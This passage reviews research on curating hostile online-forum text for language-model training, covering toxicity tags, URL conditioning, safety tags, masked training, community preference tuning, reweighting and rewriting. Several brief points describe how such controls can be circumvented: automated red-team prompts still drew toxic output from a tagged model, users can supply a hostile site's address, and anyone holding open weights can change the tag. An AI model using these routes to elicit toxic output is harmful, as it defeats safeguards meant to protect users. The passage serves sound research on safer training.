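Tags may have done badly here because GPT-2 had already finished pretraining without them. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used tags from the start, training models of GPT-2's size (124 million parameters) on 3.32 billion tokens with a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence according to its toxicity score. They always supplied the "good" tag when generating text. The tagged model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained normally, and the two models did about equally well on tests of ability. Tagging also worked better than discarding the most toxic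 documents. Adding the tags only for the last half or last tenth of training worked less well.

An attacker could still draw toxic replies from the tagged model. When Korbak's team had another model search for prompts that did this, the replies were still getting more toxic after ten rounds, though they remained much less toxic than the normal model's. Korbak's team adds that Google's PaLM 2 team later got good results on toxicity by tagging only a fraction of its pretraining data.

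They found that markers worked substantially better before each sentence than before each document, which is discouraging for community tags because a tag shared by a whole community is even coarser.

### Web addresses and other metadata

More recent work uses tags mainly to make training more efficient. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed each page's site address before its text for the first 90% of training and used untagged text for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of a standard model trained on 240 billion. The untagged stage was needed because a model trained only on tagged text scored 50.3 when tested without a tag, compared with 55.7 for standard training.

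Replacing each address with a random string worked just as well, so the gain came from grouping documents by source and didn't depend on what the addresses meant. Subreddit names should give the same gain.

The addresses also steered the model. Supplying Wikipedia's address made its writing less toxic. On a test of common sense, 4chan's address lowered the score from 54.7 to 53.6, while a trivia site's address raised it to 60.9. Gao and colleagues measured toxicity only with Wikipedia's address, but the model had evidently learned something about the writing on each site, and a user could supply 4chan's address just as easily.

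Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of tag on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. A model trained with full web addresses matched standard training after 60 billion tokens, but only on tests that gave it five worked examples first. Tags for quality (scored from 0 to 5) or for topic and format didn't speed up training, and adding the quality score to the address removed the address's benefit. They also couldn't reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' two-stage method, possibly because their data and tests were different. *Beyond URLs* (2025) likewise found that only fine-grained tags speed up training. A broad tag such as "well moderated" therefore probably wouldn't.

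Broad tags can still steer. Fan and colleagues found that topic and format tags gave them useful control over what a model wrote. They also describe a way to exaggerate a tag's effect:

adjusted probability ∝ p(token without tag) × (p(token with tag) ÷ p(token without tag))^γ

With γ = 1, this is the ordinary tagged model. Suppose an insulting word has a probability of 2% without a tag and 1% with a civil forum's tag. With γ = 1.5, its probability falls to about 0.7%, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

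Tags can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in tests on artificial languages that tags impaired a model's ability to infer from a short prompt what kind of text it was reading. A model that relied on tags to identify hostile forums might similarly be slower to recognise an untagged hostile conversation.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) shows that tagging is practical at full scale. The developers of this released model put the content type, language, domain and source before each training text, and a subreddit's name would fit the same format. *MAPLE* (2026) trains models on news with and without source tags, then tests them with and without tags. The same experiment on forum text would show whether tagging always changes a model's behaviour or does so only when a tag is supplied.

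### Safety tags and masked text

During pretraining, Maini and colleagues inserted a warning tag for unsafe content at random points in harmful passages, about one for every 20 tokens. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure compares several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, and chooses the most probable of the rest.

The best model without tags complied with 20.0% of harmful requests after further training on mathematics. With tags, the figure was about 8%. A model given the tags only during fine-tuning complied with about 30%, but it appears to have had ordinary pretraining, without the rewritten text and moral lessons. The timing of the tags may therefore explain only part of the gap between 8% and 30%.

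Warning tags can end up on harmless text when the labels behind them are inaccurate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports a recheck of 975 documents that its classifier had rated as severely harmful. The recheck confirmed that rating for 2.7% of them and found 61% to be benign, including source code and safety data sheets. Tags based on community bans would have a similar problem, because much of what people write even in rough forums is harmless.

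Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, raise a more basic objection to tags, which is that conditional training still teaches a model to write the unwanted text, and anyone with the model's weights can change the tag. They instead let the model read toxic sentences without training it to predict them, so it learns about those sentences only by predicting the acceptable ones that follow.

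They tested this on the last four billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 1B, an open model, replacing about 5% of the tokens with Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. A model trained normally on this text wrote significantly more toxic continuations. The model with masked sentences did not, yet toxic and harmless comments were easier to tell apart from its internal activity than from the normally trained model's. This advantage remained after instruction tuning. Adding only the non-toxic Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition, so the benefit came from the toxic text rather than just from extra forum conversation. The 4chan exposure experiment had no such control.

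Masking can't work on a whole community at once, because masking everything from a banned forum would leave no sentences for the model to learn to predict. A developer could instead mask each comment that moderators removed and train on the replies they left up. This would require the text of the removed comments, which is scarce for recent years, and would also mask the jokes and thanks that some moderators remove as clutter.

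### Tuning a model to a community's preferences

*ComPO* used community names during post-training. It collected pairs of answers to the same question from 187 subreddits. It treated one answer as preferred if it was posted later than the other but had at least twice as many upvotes, since earlier answers have more time to collect votes. It then tuned one copy of Llama-2 7B on these pairs with the subreddit's name before each question, and another copy without the names.

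GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in the subreddit concerned. As a control, the team also gave the model with names the name of a random subreddit from the same broad topic. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference:

| Topic | True name against no name | Random name against true name |
|---|---|---|
| History | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Finance | 56.7% | 47.8% |
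| Science | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 46.1% |

The correct subreddit name helped and a wrong one hurt, so the model had learned something specific to each community. Human judges preferred answers from the model with names 46.5% of the time and those from the model without them 37.1%. The gap was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while results for the history subreddits were mixed. Names helped less when the question revealed the subreddit. This fits the proposal's fourth premise, that a community label is useful only where the text lacks the same information.

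Upvotes measure what members like, which may have little to do with how well they behave. A developer could build similar pairs from moderation records by preferring a surviving answer to one that moderators removed from the same thread. Such pairs would teach a model each community's rules, including rules against hedging or criticising moderators. *ComPO* also warns that a model tuned this way can pick up a community's stereotypes, and it would reproduce them for anyone who supplied that community's name.

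### Choosing tags with moderation records

A developer who tags training text with community names needs moderation records only after training, to choose which name to give the model. If Reddit later bans that community, or someone finds an error in its record, the developer can switch to another name without retraining the model. If the developer had used the records to exclude text instead, the same correction would require retraining.

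A tag that rates each community, such as "good record" or "poor record", is less flexible because the developer would have to choose the ratings before training.

With either kind of tag, the model also learns how people write in the hostile forums. A company that runs the model as a service can add its chosen tag to every conversation and delete any special markers that users type. It can't easily delete subreddit names or web addresses, because users have good reasons to mention them in ordinary text. If the company releases the model's weights, users can choose any tag. Gao and colleagues didn't study how their tags interact with post-training, which might remove some of the behaviour that a developer had hoped to select.

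### Reweighting with minimum shares

Reweighting keeps a community with a poor record but uses less of its text. In the proposal's formula, w might be 0.2 for that community instead of 0.

In the experiment closest to reweighting communities, Korbak and colleagues multiplied each sentence's contribution to training by exp(−toxicity score ÷ β), where β sets the strength of the effect. With β = 0.5, a sentence with a toxicity score of 1 would count about a seventh as much as one with a score of 0. The model's writing was only slightly less toxic than with normal training, and the model was significantly less capable. The models were small and the weights applied to sentences, so weighting communities could work better. But the model would still learn from hostile text, with no tags to distinguish it from the rest.

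Weights can also protect groups that would otherwise lose too much text. A developer could set a minimum share, m, for a dialect or a political viewpoint. If U is the amount of the group's text that remains and V is the amount of everything else after weighting, the group's text must appear this many times on average:

repetitions = m × V ÷ ((1 − m) × U)

The earlier hypothetical corpus, which lost a quarter of a dialect when ten communities were dropped, still has 750,000 documents in the dialect and 98.75 million others. Training on each dialect document an average of 1.33 times restores the dialect to its original 1% share, and that much repetition is a small drawback.

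Scarce text needs much more repetition to reach a minimum share of the training data. Suppose 0.03% of a six-trillion-token corpus is in a dialect, roughly the share that native speakers' checks suggest for African American Language in C4. That is 1.8 billion tokens. A minimum share of 0.1% would require about 3.3 repetitions. A minimum of 1% would require about 34, so the model would train on about 60 billion tokens drawn from 1.8 billion tokens of distinct text.

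Repeating text a few times is normal, and the corpus for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* repeats some documents two to seven times because of their quality. But more repetition makes a model more likely to memorise particular sentences instead of learning how people use the dialect. This may have happened to the models trained on repeated partisan tweets. No known study has measured how many repetitions of a dialect's text are worthwhile, or tested minimum shares for dialects or viewpoints in pretraining.

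A minimum share also multiplies labelling mistakes. If a developer relied on the dialect detector that mistook lists of rappers' names for African American Language, the model would train on those lists 34 times. A developer who set minimum shares for viewpoints would also have to decide what share each one deserves.

Before repeating any documents, a developer could restore acceptable ones from the excluded communities. If a classifier and native speakers approved 200,000 of the 250,000 dialect documents lost in the hypothetical corpus, the repetitions needed would fall from 1.33 to 1.05. This would also add writing by people otherwise missing from the corpus.

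### Rewriting hostile text

Rewriting is meant to remove hostile wording while keeping the information. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) had Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrite 100,000 message-and-reply pairs from 4chan's politics board to remove the toxic content. The average toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, close to the 0.14 average for conversations that Gemini invented from scratch.

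To test whether the rewriting preserved information, the team had Gemini turn facts from the original messages into questions and answers. The team then fine-tuned a smaller Gemini model on the rewritten messages and gave it 5,000 of the questions. The model answered 92% correctly, more than before fine-tuning. But the questions covered only facts that Gemini had extracted. The team also didn't test a model trained on the original messages, a comparison that would have shown how much information the rewriting lost.

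Some of the forum's style also survived. Gemini Pro 1.5 failed to identify the fine-tuned model's replies as machine-written 31% of the time, compared with 4.2% before fine-tuning. The rewritten messages were more varied than the conversations Gemini invented.

Rewriting a dataset can take up to about a third as much computing power as training on it, according to Jiang and colleagues, though smaller models could do it with less. Developers could also reduce the amount needed by using moderation records to choose which communities' text to rewrite. Rewriting only 1% of a corpus would add at most about 0.3% to the computing power used for training. A document classifier could narrow the selection further.

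Rewriting can make community text less useful for teaching dispositions such as patience, because it can remove what a good reply responds to. If one person writes an insult and another answers patiently, rewriting the insult leaves a patient answer to a polite remark, which is a much weaker example of patience. A developer could keep the provocation and rewrite only bad replies to it. This resembles Maini and colleagues' approach of pairing harmful requests with refusals, but nobody has tested it on forum arguments. The rewritten replies would reflect how the rewriting model responds to provocation more than how the community does. The model might also turn dialect into standard English, so native speakers would need to check the rewrites.

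A model trained on rewritten text has much less hostile writing to imitate, and no tag can elicit behaviour it never learned. But it may also be worse at recognising hostility, as Wang and colleagues found with models trained on no toxic text. It would also miss any benefit like that in the 4chan exposure experiment, where including some hostile text in pretraining made toxicity easier to remove later.
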